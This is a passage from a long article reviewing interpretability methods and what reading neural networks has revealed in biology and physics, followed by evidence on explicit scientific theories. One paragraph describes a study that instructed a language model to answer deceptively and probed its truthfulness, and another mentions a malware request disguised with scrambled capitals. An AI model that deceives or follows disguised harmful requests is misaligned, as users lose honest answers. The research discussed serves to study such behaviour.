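| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

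Because the gaps are small, high scores on these tests can't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts, though the trained features may still be meaningful.

### Working out what a feature responds to

An autoencoder returns numbered directions without names. To name one, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common, often with the help of a language model. The astronomer could instead plot the direction's activation against quantities she can calculate. If the activation falls to a quarter whenever the distance from the sun doubles, the direction may represent the sun's pull.

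The examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead, as Ameisen and colleagues found when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. One feature responded to sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. In the example texts, answers ending in 5 followed, so they first thought the feature represented those answers. They could correct the label because addition has few enough cases to test them all. Most subjects have too many cases for that, so the astronomer should predict which new inputs will activate the feature, and which won't, before she tests them.

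### Testing whether the network uses the feature

A feature with a good label might still have no influence on the forecast. Activation patching tests this by replacing some activations with values from another run and measuring how the output changes:

effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

M is a number that summarizes the output. For the astronomer, it could be the bend, the distance by which the forecast departs from straight-line motion. In the units used earlier, with 0.2 units of time between observations, Newton's law gives a bend of 0.04 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 2. She runs the network on a planet at distance 1 but sets the suspected distance feature to its value for a planet at distance 2. If the bend drops to 0.016, the effect is 0.024, or 80% of the full difference of 0.03, so most of distance's influence seems to pass through this feature. If the bend stays at 0.04,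 the probe or autoencoder may have found information that the network doesn't use.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features that align with a probe to those that affect a model's answers. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and examined a probe that reads truthfulness from its activations. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly small changes to each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

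Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers when the set had 16 features and 27% when it had 54. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. These results come from one probe on one model, and the probe's direction as a whole was known to affect the answers. Choosing features by how active they were, as well as by their fit with the probe, raised the share of changed answers to 17.6%. Even so, the features that contribute most to a successful probe may have little effect on the model's answers.

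A probe's accuracy doesn't always show whether a network uses the information the probe reads. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes tests on networks that count objects in pictures. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the objects' activations, but patching those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching them did change the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them.

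The result of patching depends on which replacement values the researcher picks, and the patched network may be in a state that never occurs naturally, with coordinates for one distance and a feature for another. Other parts of the network can also compensate. When researchers remove a component of a language model, later components can make up part of the loss. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this with experiments on zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's singing at once, whereas permanent damage to it disrupts singing only temporarily. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a small effect that a feature is unused, or tell from a large one what the feature does.

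### Tracing a circuit

To learn how the network gets from positions to a forecast, the astronomer needs to know how features act on each other. Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain two kinds of parts. Attention moves information between positions in the input, and blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position. A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in this process but not the step that produced them. A transcoder is a similar network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using few features at a time:

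z = ReLU(E·h_in + c)

h_out ≈ D·z

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. They put the transcoder in place of every MLP and drew a graph of which features influenced which on a given prompt. Each arrow in the graph has a strength:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Suppose one feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a target feature, and another has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2. Their influences are 1.0 and −0.6. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLPs exactly, so the graph also contains error nodes, which supply the difference. If an error node adds 0.4, the target receives 0.8 in total and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. Ignoring signs, features account for 1.6 of the 2.0 units of influence, or 80%, and the other 20%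 comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

In one example, a language model received the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its abbreviation, N, and completed the abbreviation with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one from each remaining word. For example, features for "Digital" activated features for writing a D in the right place. All three paths led to features for writing "DAG".

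The errors are substantial. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs in an 18-layer model with the transcoder's, the model's most likely next word or word fragment matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Adding the error nodes and copying the attention patterns from the original run makes the outputs match exactly on a given prompt, but it doesn't explain the errors. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

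Two scores measure how much the features explain. Completeness is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features, as in the 80% above. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that can be followed all the way from the prompt to the output. In one of the team's representative graphs for the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and replacement 0.61. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for these methods, reached about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on two small models. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a comparison published in November, the best of four designs scored 0.90 and 0.62. The models and prompts differ, so these figures don't form a trend. In each case, between a fifth and two fifths of the influence can't be followed from prompt to output.

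A graph can also match the model's outputs but describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by changing features in both the transcoder version and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the differences grew with each further layer. Such graphs are therefore more reliable for individual steps than for long chains of steps.

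The graphs also don't show how attention selects which parts of the input to use. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked B when asked to choose from three options for the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature marking option B as correct, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. This would matter to the astronomer because the networks that Liu and colleagues trained learned ellipses or Newton's law depending on how many past positions they could use. A graph would show her which positions supplied information, but not how the network selected them.

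Each graph is also a lot to read. Ameisen and colleagues usually cut the number of nodes to about a tenth, which reduced the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. The smaller graphs often still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

### From the network to the world

Everything so far concerns the network itself. Hu and colleagues separate two inferences that anyone reading knowledge out of a network has to make. The first is from activations to a mechanism in the model, and the second is from that mechanism to one in the world.

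For the first, they set out five principles and warn that every result depends partly on how it was measured. The astronomer should treat her choice of unit, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis. She should separate information the network holds from information it uses, and show what a component does as well as that it matters. Then she should work out how the components depend on each other, and check which parts of her account still hold when she changes the conditions or retrains the network. For example, suppose patching shows that a feature affects the bend in the orbit. The feature might represent distance, the pull itself, or just the scale of an ellipse. To tell these apart, she could change the sun's mass in the input data. At a given distance, a feature for the pull should change with the mass, while one for distance should not.

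Even if she shows that the network computes a pull proportional to 1/d², the second inference can still fail, because a network may predict its data by a different process from the one that produced them. She could understand an ellipse-fitting network perfectly and still be wrong to conclude that planets fit curves to their own past positions. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses. Experiments or new measurements, independent of the model where possible, have to establish whether the mechanism also exists outside the model.

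The astronomer would be claiming something about the world, that the sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. To test this, she needs observations that could prove it wrong, preferably from outside the range of the training data, because more forecasts from the network would only test the network. Suppose the network saw only planets at distances from 1 to 2, and the true pull were proportional to 1/d^1.9. At distance 2, the pull would be about 7% stronger than the inverse-square law predicts, which she might not detect in noisy records. At distance 10, it would be about 26% stronger, so measuring the path of a distant comet would be a much better test.

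## What reading networks has revealed about the world

The astronomer's last step was to test her claim on a distant comet. Few findings from real networks have reached that stage, mostly because biologists or physicists already knew them. Recovering known facts is a good check on the tools, but microscope AI is meant to teach us something new. Each success therefore raises the questions of whether the finding was new, whether it required looking inside a network, and whether a simpler analysis would have found it too.

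### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Some of the letters in this DNA carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a network with 7 billion weights, to predict sequences of letters and tags. Prima Mente then trained a classifier that uses Pleiades' activations for a person's DNA fragments to estimate whether that person has Alzheimer's disease. The training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

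*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in January 2026, examines what information Pleiades uses to diagnose Alzheimer's. Probes could recover both the methylation and the length of a DNA fragment from the model's last layer, but that didn't show which of the two the classifier used. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and used gradients to estimate how strongly each feature influenced the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. This surprised the team, because earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

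Goodfire then checked whether fragment length works without the network. It calculated seven measures of length, such as the median and the share of unusually short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates it kept the 11 that its selection procedure chose in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training group, and combined them in a simple weighted formula. It tested the formula and two kinds of measurement proposed in earlier papers on 25 people from a separate study. Each was scored by AUROC, the probability that a random patient ranks above a random person without the disease, so guessing gives 0.5.

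| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Which cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With so few people, the intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap widely, so the test doesn't show which works better. On a set of Parkinson's patients, the final classifier did no better than guessing (0.51), which suggests it isn't just detecting brain disease in general. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected. For example, if one clinic let blood stand longer before processing it, the fragments could differ for reasons unrelated to the disease. The second group makes this less likely, because different people collected its samples. Tests on larger groups are under way.

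The finding seems to be new for Alzheimer's. But cancer researchers had been using fragment length for years, and anyone who borrowed the idea could have run the same selection on the same 81 people without a network. Pleiades gave Goodfire a reason to try length first and some of the size ranges to look at. Goodfire claims little more than that, and calls the method "hypothesis triage". Measuring how much time this saves would require a second team that chose its candidates without the network.

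### Known biology in models of DNA, proteins and cells

Evo 2 is a network that predicts the next letter of DNA. The nonprofit Arc Institute trained it on more than 9 trillion letters from all domains of life and released it in February 2025. *Nature* published the work a year later (Arc Institute, *Evo 2*, 2026).

Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes sparse autoencoders trained on several of the network's layers. The team concentrated on layer 26 of 32, where the features looked most interesting at first inspection. Some features were active on the parts of genes that encode proteins, others on the boundaries of those parts, and others on viral DNA that had ended up in bacterial genomes. Some were active on DNA that encodes an alpha helix, a common spiral shape in proteins, although Evo 2 was trained only on DNA.

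To check such labels, Goodfire compared the features with existing annotations of genomes, using a version of the F1 score. The basic score combines precision, the share of a feature's activity that falls inside the annotated regions, with recall, the share of those regions that the feature catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 80% of a feature's activity falls inside known tRNA genes and it catches half of those genes, its score is 0.62. A high score is good evidence for the label, but a feature can get one only if its concept is already in a database. A feature that tracks something biologists have never noticed would score as badly as one that tracks nothing. These results therefore show that the tools can find real biology, but the results contain no new biology, since ordinary gene-finding programs already mark protein-coding regions and tRNA genes.

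Protein models have produced similar findings. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews work on ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in it for binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, and for recurring structural patterns. Biologists had catalogued both long before. A binding-site feature becomes more useful when it is active on a protein whose database entry lists no binding site, because a laboratory can then check whether the entry is incomplete.

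Images of cells are a harder test, since nobody has a full list of the concepts a network might use for them. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* presents a method related to sparse autoencoders for networks trained on microscope images. It first rescales the activations according to how untreated cells vary, which helps the effects of a treatment stand out. The resulting features matched cell types and altered genes that the experimenters already knew about. The method also picked up subtle changes in cell shape. These are better candidates for new knowledge, although a conventional program that measures cell size and outline might find some of them too.

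### The evolutionary tree in Evo 2

In August 2025, Goodfire reported that Evo 2's activations also reflect the evolutionary tree of bacteria. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an independent replication, explains the method. Goodfire took more than 2,400 species whose places on the tree biologists had already worked out. For each one, it ran stretches covering about 5% of the genome through the network and averaged the activations in layer 24 to get a single point for the species. It then linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two species along these links.

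These distances had a correlation of 0.78 with evolutionary distance. Goodfire also trained a ten-dimensional projection to match the tree, and this reached 0.98 on groups of species held out of training. The replication, which took four and a half days and used 2,458 species, got only 0.38 for the distances and 0.50 for the projection. The 0.50 comes from species used in training, which should inflate it. The replication team suspects that its choice of species, which may have covered the tree unevenly, lowered the correlations. It also had to guess several settings that Goodfire hadn't specified. Both groups found some relation between the activations and the tree, but its strength is uncertain.

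Biologists had already built the tree from DNA, and the projection couldn't have been trained without it, so the tree wasn't a discovery. It's also unclear whether Evo 2 represents ancestry. Related bacteria tend to have similar proportions of the letters G and C and similar frequencies of short letter combinations. If the activations reflect these statistics, relatives will land near each other even if the network computes nothing about descent. Averaging over many stretches of a genome hides similarities at particular positions but preserves the genome-wide statistics.

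A natural control is to replace the activations with counts of short DNA "words". Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, did this for 57 other tasks, such as recognizing promoters, the stretches where a cell starts reading a gene. They trained a standard classifier on the frequencies of all 4,096 possible six-letter words. It beat a classifier trained on the activations of Evo2-1B, a smaller version of the network, on 52 of the 57 tasks. Adding the activations to the word counts made the classifier do worse on 48 tasks.

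Other DNA networks did better. Adding NTv3's activations to the word counts improved results on 46 of the 57 tasks. When Civale and colleagues shuffled each sequence without changing its six-letter word counts, classifiers using NTv3's activations became less accurate, so the activations contain useful information about order that the counts lack. Goodfire's results came from an earlier layer of a larger model than Evo2-1B, so the Evo2-1B results don't refute them. But they show that a DNA network's success on a task means little until someone has tried word counts on the same task.

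Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, tested the role of position more directly. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a promoter with one damaged part can work again if a stretch rich in the letters A and T lies at the right place upstream, but not if the stretch lies elsewhere. Evo2-1B gave the repaired promoter a higher probability than the damaged one in 60% of comparisons. But it ranked the repaired promoter above a version with the same letters and the stretch in the wrong place in only 46%, about what guessing would give. Its scores correlated strongly (0.96) with the share of A and T in the sequence.

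A model with about 100 parameters got 100% and 98% on the same two comparisons. Cheng and Zhang had written the position rules into it, so its success shows only that the task is solvable. The benchmark has only 650 sequences, mostly artificial. It measures the network's output probabilities, so Evo2-1B's activations could still hold information about position that those probabilities don't reflect.

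### Co-expression in place of gene regulation

Gene regulation was a more ambitious target. Geneformer and scGPT are networks that were each trained on data from about 30 million cells, showing how actively each cell uses, or expresses, its genes. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on or off, and biologists hoped to read from the networks which factors control which genes.

The training data make this difficult. Suppose factor A switches on genes B and C. In ordinary cells, B and C rise and fall together, so B predicts C very well. But shutting down B leaves C unchanged, because B doesn't control it. A network trained only on ordinary cells does well if it links B to C, and nothing in its training corrects the mistake.

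Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested the networks against experiments in which researchers had reduced the activity of one gene at a time. The main dataset covered more than 640,000 cells from the K562 cell line. If attention reflects regulation, strong attention between two genes should predict that one changes when researchers suppress the other. For Geneformer, Kendiukhov compared attention with plain correlation and with each gene's variance, which measures how much its expression differs from cell to cell.

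| Predictor of which genes change | AUROC, K562 cells | AUROC, retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, in a late layer | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Variance of the gene alone | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Attention was no better than correlation in K562 cells but clearly better in retinal cells. In an experiment that raised gene activity instead of lowering it, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65). Variance beat both in the two cell types shown, although it doesn't depend on which gene the researchers suppressed. Some genes change a lot in any experiment. In K562 cells, adding attention to simple statistics about each gene barely changed the score (−0.0004).

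Kendiukhov also switched off some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads, the units that move information between genes. Removing the 50 that best matched known regulation had no significant effect on these predictions, while removing 20 random ones lowered the score slightly. However, suppressing one gene also changes others indirectly, so a network could represent some direct links and still score poorly on this test.

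Attention is only one part of a network, so useful knowledge might be elsewhere. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained autoencoders on every layer of both networks and found 82,525 features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT. About half of Geneformer's features matched known groups of genes, such as those involved in cell division. Kendiukhov switched off 50 of these features one at a time. For the typical feature, this affected the genes in its own group 2.4 times as much as other genes, so Geneformer seems to use at least some of these features.

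The test for regulation went much worse. Kendiukhov gave Geneformer data from cells in which one of 100 genes had been suppressed. At least one feature changed for 92 of the genes. Of the 100 genes, 48 were transcription factors with known targets, and the changed features matched those targets for only 3 of the 48. An autoencoder trained on cells from several tissues raised the number to 5, but none of the original 3 was among them, which suggests that at least some of the matches were due to chance.

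Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not the autoencoders. The result fits this conclusion but doesn't establish it. The test used only 20 cells for each suppressed gene, fewer than three features responded on average, and the list of known targets is incomplete. Autoencoders can also miss rare features, as the previous section described. Running the same test on a network known to contain regulatory links would show how many of those links the test can detect. Still, two quite different methods found plenty of co-expression in the same network and little sign of regulation.

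### Orbits without gravity

Physics allows a cleaner test, because the law is known and researchers can simulate as much data as they like. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999).

They reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should easily learn other things that depend on the same quantities. In Newton's account, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything that follows. They made 100 small datasets from simple functions of these quantities and retrained the network on each. The retrained network often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for nearly identical ones.

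Next, they retrained the network to output the force on a planet and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula, to find the law its answers followed. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which depends on a mass, m₁, but not on distance. The method can find the law when a model uses it, since the same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

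Neither test examines the network's internals, and a network could in principle compute something for one task and fail to reuse it for another. Liu and colleagues looked inside the network, which received each coordinate value as a separate label, with nothing to indicate that label 3,000 lies next to label 3,001. After training, the best linear readout of the labels' positions had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network with such inaccurate positions would have difficulty computing distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

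They then trained new networks on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to make the predictions more stable. Probes for the force and for the shape of the ellipse gave opposite results, depending on how many past positions a network could use.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The result for two positions is weaker evidence for Newton's law than it looks. The formula from the first section can be rearranged to give the pull from three positions:

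pull × Δt² ≈ next − 2 × current + previous

If a network accurately predicts an object's third position from the previous two, a probe may be able to recover the force on the object by simple arithmetic, even if the network never calculates 1/d². To show that the network does calculate it, someone would have to change the network's suspected internal representation of the force and see how the prediction changes.

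The network with 100 positions forecast more accurately, because noise has less effect on a curve fitted through many points. Someone who trained several networks and kept the most accurate would therefore have kept the one that fits ellipses. Training rewards accurate predictions, so a network keeps a mechanism only if it predicts better than the alternatives or is easier to learn. If a shortcut does as well, there may be no mechanism for even perfect tools to find.

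### Does interpretability describe only the model?

Posner and colleagues argue from this mixed record that ordinary training does nothing to make a network's internal calculations mirror the processes that produced its data, although researchers hope they will. The orbit network suggests to them that the main obstacle is what the models contain, rather than how hard they are to read. Interpretability is therefore "about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". They conclude that a system has to organize its knowledge into reusable mechanisms while it is learning, and propose a design for doing so.

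Taken literally, the slogan applies to any instrument. A thermometer reading is a fact about the thermometer until someone has checked it against known temperatures. The more important question is how often a network contains something that is both true of the world and new to people, and the evidence on that mostly favours Posner and colleagues. They can also point to Liu's experiment, in which choices made before training determined what could be read from the network. But Liu's group knew from Newton's mechanics that two positions are enough. Scientists looking for an unknown law wouldn't know which restriction to impose.

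People can learn a lot from a network even if it contains no model of the underlying mechanism. Suppose an astronomer in 1600 believed that planets move on circles whose centers move along other circles. A network that fitted ellipses to the planets' orbits would not contain the law of gravity, but if she could work out what it was doing, she would learn that orbits are ellipses. That would be true, new to her, and a step towards the law of gravity.

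The Alzheimer's study has the same structure. Pleiades may contain nothing about what causes Alzheimer's, and fragment length doesn't explain the disease either. But once Goodfire had written its formula, anyone could test it on new patients without trusting Pleiades or the autoencoder. If Goodfire had misread the network, the formula would probably have failed on the second group. Similarly, when researchers drew new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero, they could check whether the concepts improved grandmasters' play.

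The reply is strongest for forecasting and diagnosis, where a stable correlation is useful in itself, and much weaker for treatment. A doctor needs to know what will happen if a drug blocks gene B, and a network that has learned only that B and C rise together will give the wrong answer. Kendiukhov suggests also training the network on experiments that suppress genes. A false link between B and C would then cause prediction errors, so training would push the network towards the real link, and a microscope would have a better chance of finding it.

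## How well stated theories predict

Bengio's group hopes to avoid mistakes like the false link between genes B and C by having a Scientist AI state what causes what. Few people would use such a system, though, if its forecasts were much worse than an ordinary network's. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say they expect a system built on readable theories to predict at least as well as one large network trained directly on the data. They expect the same in fields where scientists have no adequate theory and simply fit a network to their measurements.

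### The argument for readable mechanisms

Bengio and colleagues expect theories made of small causal mechanisms to generalize to new situations better than a single network does, because such theories represent each influence separately. If the astronomer turns from the sun to a star twice as heavy, she can change the mass in Newton's law and keep the rest, but she has no single number to change in a network where the sun's mass is spread across millions of weights.

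The theories also don't have to answer questions by themselves. Suppose it rains on 20% of nights, a sprinkler runs on 10% of nights regardless of the weather, and either one always wets the grass. This theory runs from causes to effects, but someone who finds wet grass wants to go the other way and know whether it rained:

P(rain | wet) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.71

With many possible causes, the sum in the denominator becomes too long to compute, so the design uses a neural network for this step. Bengio and colleagues note that existing scientific theories also predict well mainly when people combine them with simulators and other computing tools.

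Both systems in the comparison therefore contain an opaque network, which learns directly from the data in one system and from worlds simulated with readable theories in the other. The paper gives reasons for preferring the second system but no experimental evidence, and those reasons apply only if a compact theory exists and the search finds it.

Scientist AI's components provide little evidence about how well stated theories predict, because GFlowNets have sampled only small causal graphs. With five variables, there are 29,281 possible graphs without loops, few enough to score every one and compare the samples with the exact posterior, but with twenty there are about 10^72, too many to score. Even if the samples matched the posterior perfectly, that would show only that the sampling works, and the sampled theories might still predict worse than a neural network.

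### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. No written theory predicts these shapes as well as AlphaFold, a series of neural networks from Google DeepMind. AlphaFold's public database covers more than 200 million proteins. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls AlphaFold 2 a qualitative advance and cites it as the leading example of accurate prediction without an explicit theory. Around 1990, King worked on a simpler part of the problem, using machine-learned rules that people could read.

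Bengio's group could reply that folding does have a short theory, the physics of atoms, and that their design leaves the hard calculations to a network. But the network would have to learn from simulated examples, and simulating proteins atom by atom as they fold takes an enormous amount of computation. AlphaFold instead learned from structures that laboratories had already measured.

A Scientist AI could use those measurements too. If it found no compact theory that fitted them, it could use the last resort the 2025 paper allows, a "theory" consisting of a specialized network's settings. It might then predict as well as AlphaFold, but its theory would be just as unreadable. The claims about accuracy and readability could both hold for protein folding only if there were a compact, usable theory that biologists have missed.

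### Equations that fit and equations that are right

Equation discovery, also called symbolic regression, is a search for formulas. Vafa and colleagues applied it to their orbit network. BACON, an early system that King describes, looked for ratios and products that stay constant. For the planets, such a search can find that the cube of the distance from the sun divided by the square of the orbital period is the same for all of them. If distance is measured in multiples of the Earth's distance from the sun and time in Earth years, this ratio is 1 for the Earth and 5.2³ / 11.9², or about 0.99, for Jupiter.

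*InsightSR* (2026) reports exactly recovering 95% of the formulas in a benchmark of textbook physics, but language models may have memorized many of them. According to *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), the 239 problems in the benchmark LLM-SRBench are meant to prevent this. Some are known equations rewritten in unfamiliar forms, and others are synthetic. On the rewritten equations, *InsightSR* raised the best accuracy from 50% to 80%.

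Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RISR*, tested their program on 129 synthetic problems from biology, chemistry, physics and materials science, which combine known terms with invented ones. The program shows a language model where the current formula goes wrong, prompts it for a better one and fits the new formula's constants numerically. A formula passes if at least 95% of its predictions on new data are within 1% of the true value. A separate check tests whether the formula has the right form, meaning that some choice of constants would turn it into the true equation. The table compares the program with PySR, which evolves formulas without a language model, and with two earlier systems that use one.

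| Method | Predictions pass | Right form |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| LLM-SR, with a 480-billion-weight model | 41.1% | 5.4% |
| SR-Scientist, with a 120-billion-weight model | 63.6% | 7.0% |
| RISR, with a 30-billion-weight model | 63.6% | 13.2% |

RISR's formulas also passed on 56% of the problems when the test data lay outside the range used for fitting. Since only 13% had the right form, the program found a wrong but accurate formula for at least two problems in five. Fitting the formulas' constants more carefully, without changing their form, had raised the pass rate within the training range from 36% to 60%. The out-of-range result partly supports Bengio and colleagues, because it shows that short, readable formulas can predict well in new conditions. But someone who read the formulas to learn the mechanism would usually learn the wrong one. The benchmark also compares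 equation-finding programs only with each other, so it can't show whether an opaque network would have predicted better.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, set a harder standard. They collected 118 problems from current research, with real data and the formulas that scientists had published for them. For most measures of error, the score is:

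score = 100 × (1 − ½ × error / error of the best published formula)

A formula that ties with the published one scores 50, and one with a fifth less error scores 60. GPT-6 had the highest average score of 14 language models, at 51.3. For 46 of the problems, none of the models could reproduce the published formula from memory, and on these GPT-6 clearly beat the published formula 59% of the time. So current models can write formulas that fit about as well as the best that specialists have published, and not only by remembering them.

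Huang and colleagues also checked whether each formula respected constraints from the scientific literature. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid in 53.6% of comparisons, counting ties in validity as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

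In a second test, models ran experiments in simulations that followed altered versions of the published laws. GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42% of cases, compared with an average of about 12% across models. One simulation used a modified version of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a material. All 14 models found the published part of the modified version, but none found all of it.

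GPT-5.4-mini also often failed to pick the best of its own formulas. In 60% of its choices from five candidates, another candidate was at least as good on both fit and validity and better on one. A Scientist AI would instead weigh theories by length as well as fit, and its data would include everything else it had read about nuclear physics. In principle this should count against a false peak, but nobody has tested it.

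Sometimes the available data can't decide between theories at all. In Newton's law the sun's pull is GM/d², so doubling G and halving M changes no prediction. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, built a program that detects such cases by calculating how each prediction responds to small changes in each constant. Here the responses are:

change per unit of G = M / d²

change per unit of M = G / d²

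Their ratio is the same at every distance, so no further observation of an orbit can separate the two constants. The astronomer would need a different kind of experiment, such as measuring the attraction between two known masses in a laboratory.

Shetty and Braga-Neto applied this kind of analysis to DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which language models experiment in simulated worlds and then explain the physics. In two worlds, a top grade required choosing between two explanations that no permitted experiment could tell apart. All 15 models that predicted the motion accurately in those worlds failed on explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds without this problem. A Scientist AI that worked as intended would keep both explanations, weighted by their prior probabilities.

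### Agents that propose and test mechanisms

Machines that assign probabilities to stated hypotheses are older than language models. King led the development of Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam wrote competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose and carried out experiments to decide between them, and revised their probabilities. King credits Adam with being the first machine to make new scientific findings through its own cycle of hypotheses and experiments.

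Among recent systems, the one Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes comes closest to the 2025 plan. The language model only proposes candidate models, written as equations or small simulations. Ordinary code then fits their constants, weighs them and picks the experiment on which the weighted models disagree most. If even the best candidate fits badly, the code asks the language model for more. One version uses these weights:

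weight ∝ (mean squared error)^(−N/2) × N^(−C/2)

N is the number of measurements and C the number of constants in the model. With 25 measurements, each extra constant divides a model's weight by 5, so it is worth adding only if it cuts the squared error by more than about 12%. This penalty on constants serves the same purpose as the length penalty in a Scientist AI.

Murphy tested the agent on 57 simulated enzyme reactions, whose speed depends on seven quantities such as temperature and acidity. After 25 experiments, its predictions met the benchmark's standard in 78.4% of runs. LLM-AutoSciLab, an agent that combines a language model with PySR, met it in 15.8% of runs with the same number of experiments. Murphy's agent had the advantage of starting with nine textbook mechanisms, but 48 of the reactions didn't follow any of them. On those 48, the pass rate after 15 experiments was about 40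 percentage points higher with the language model's proposals than without them.

Murphy also came closer than the equation benchmarks to testing the claim about readable theories. In a second set-up, the same language model predicted new results from the list of past experiments without writing down a model. The explicit models predicted better for the enzymes, for blood sugar in 30 simulated patients and for the firing of simulated neurons. They did so even when the language model received the results of the experiments Murphy's agent had chosen.

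This is good evidence that explicit theories help when data are scarce and the system consists of familiar kinds of mechanism. It is much weaker evidence about protein folding, because the opaque method here was a language model given at most a few dozen experiments, whereas AlphaFold trained on many measured structures. Murphy also points out that the explicit approach used extra numerical fitting and simulation, so the two methods didn't have equal computing power.

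The results are relevant to only part of the Scientist AI design. They support proposing theories separately from weighing them, but in the enzyme test the agent predicted with its highest-weighted model and did not average across models. It also never kept more than 24 candidates for a reaction, far fewer than a Scientist AI would average over. The agent relied on an ordinary language model, which the 2026 design avoids.

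### Whether language models hold coherent probabilities

Murphy did not use the language model to supply probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested what happens when a model has to supply them. They began with Dutch books, sets of bets priced at someone's own stated probabilities that are certain to lose that person money. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a comet returning and 0.5 to it not returning. It should then be willing to pay 0.6 and 0.5 for two tickets, each worth 1 if its outcome occurs. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the model spends 1.1, receives 1 and loses 0.1 whether or not the comet returns.

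The researchers gave three language models 30 sets of related questions about future events. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, they could construct a Dutch book for more than half of the sets with almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked related questions in one conversation, they could do so for 10% of the sets with Gemini 2.5 Pro and for one set with Gemma 4 31B.

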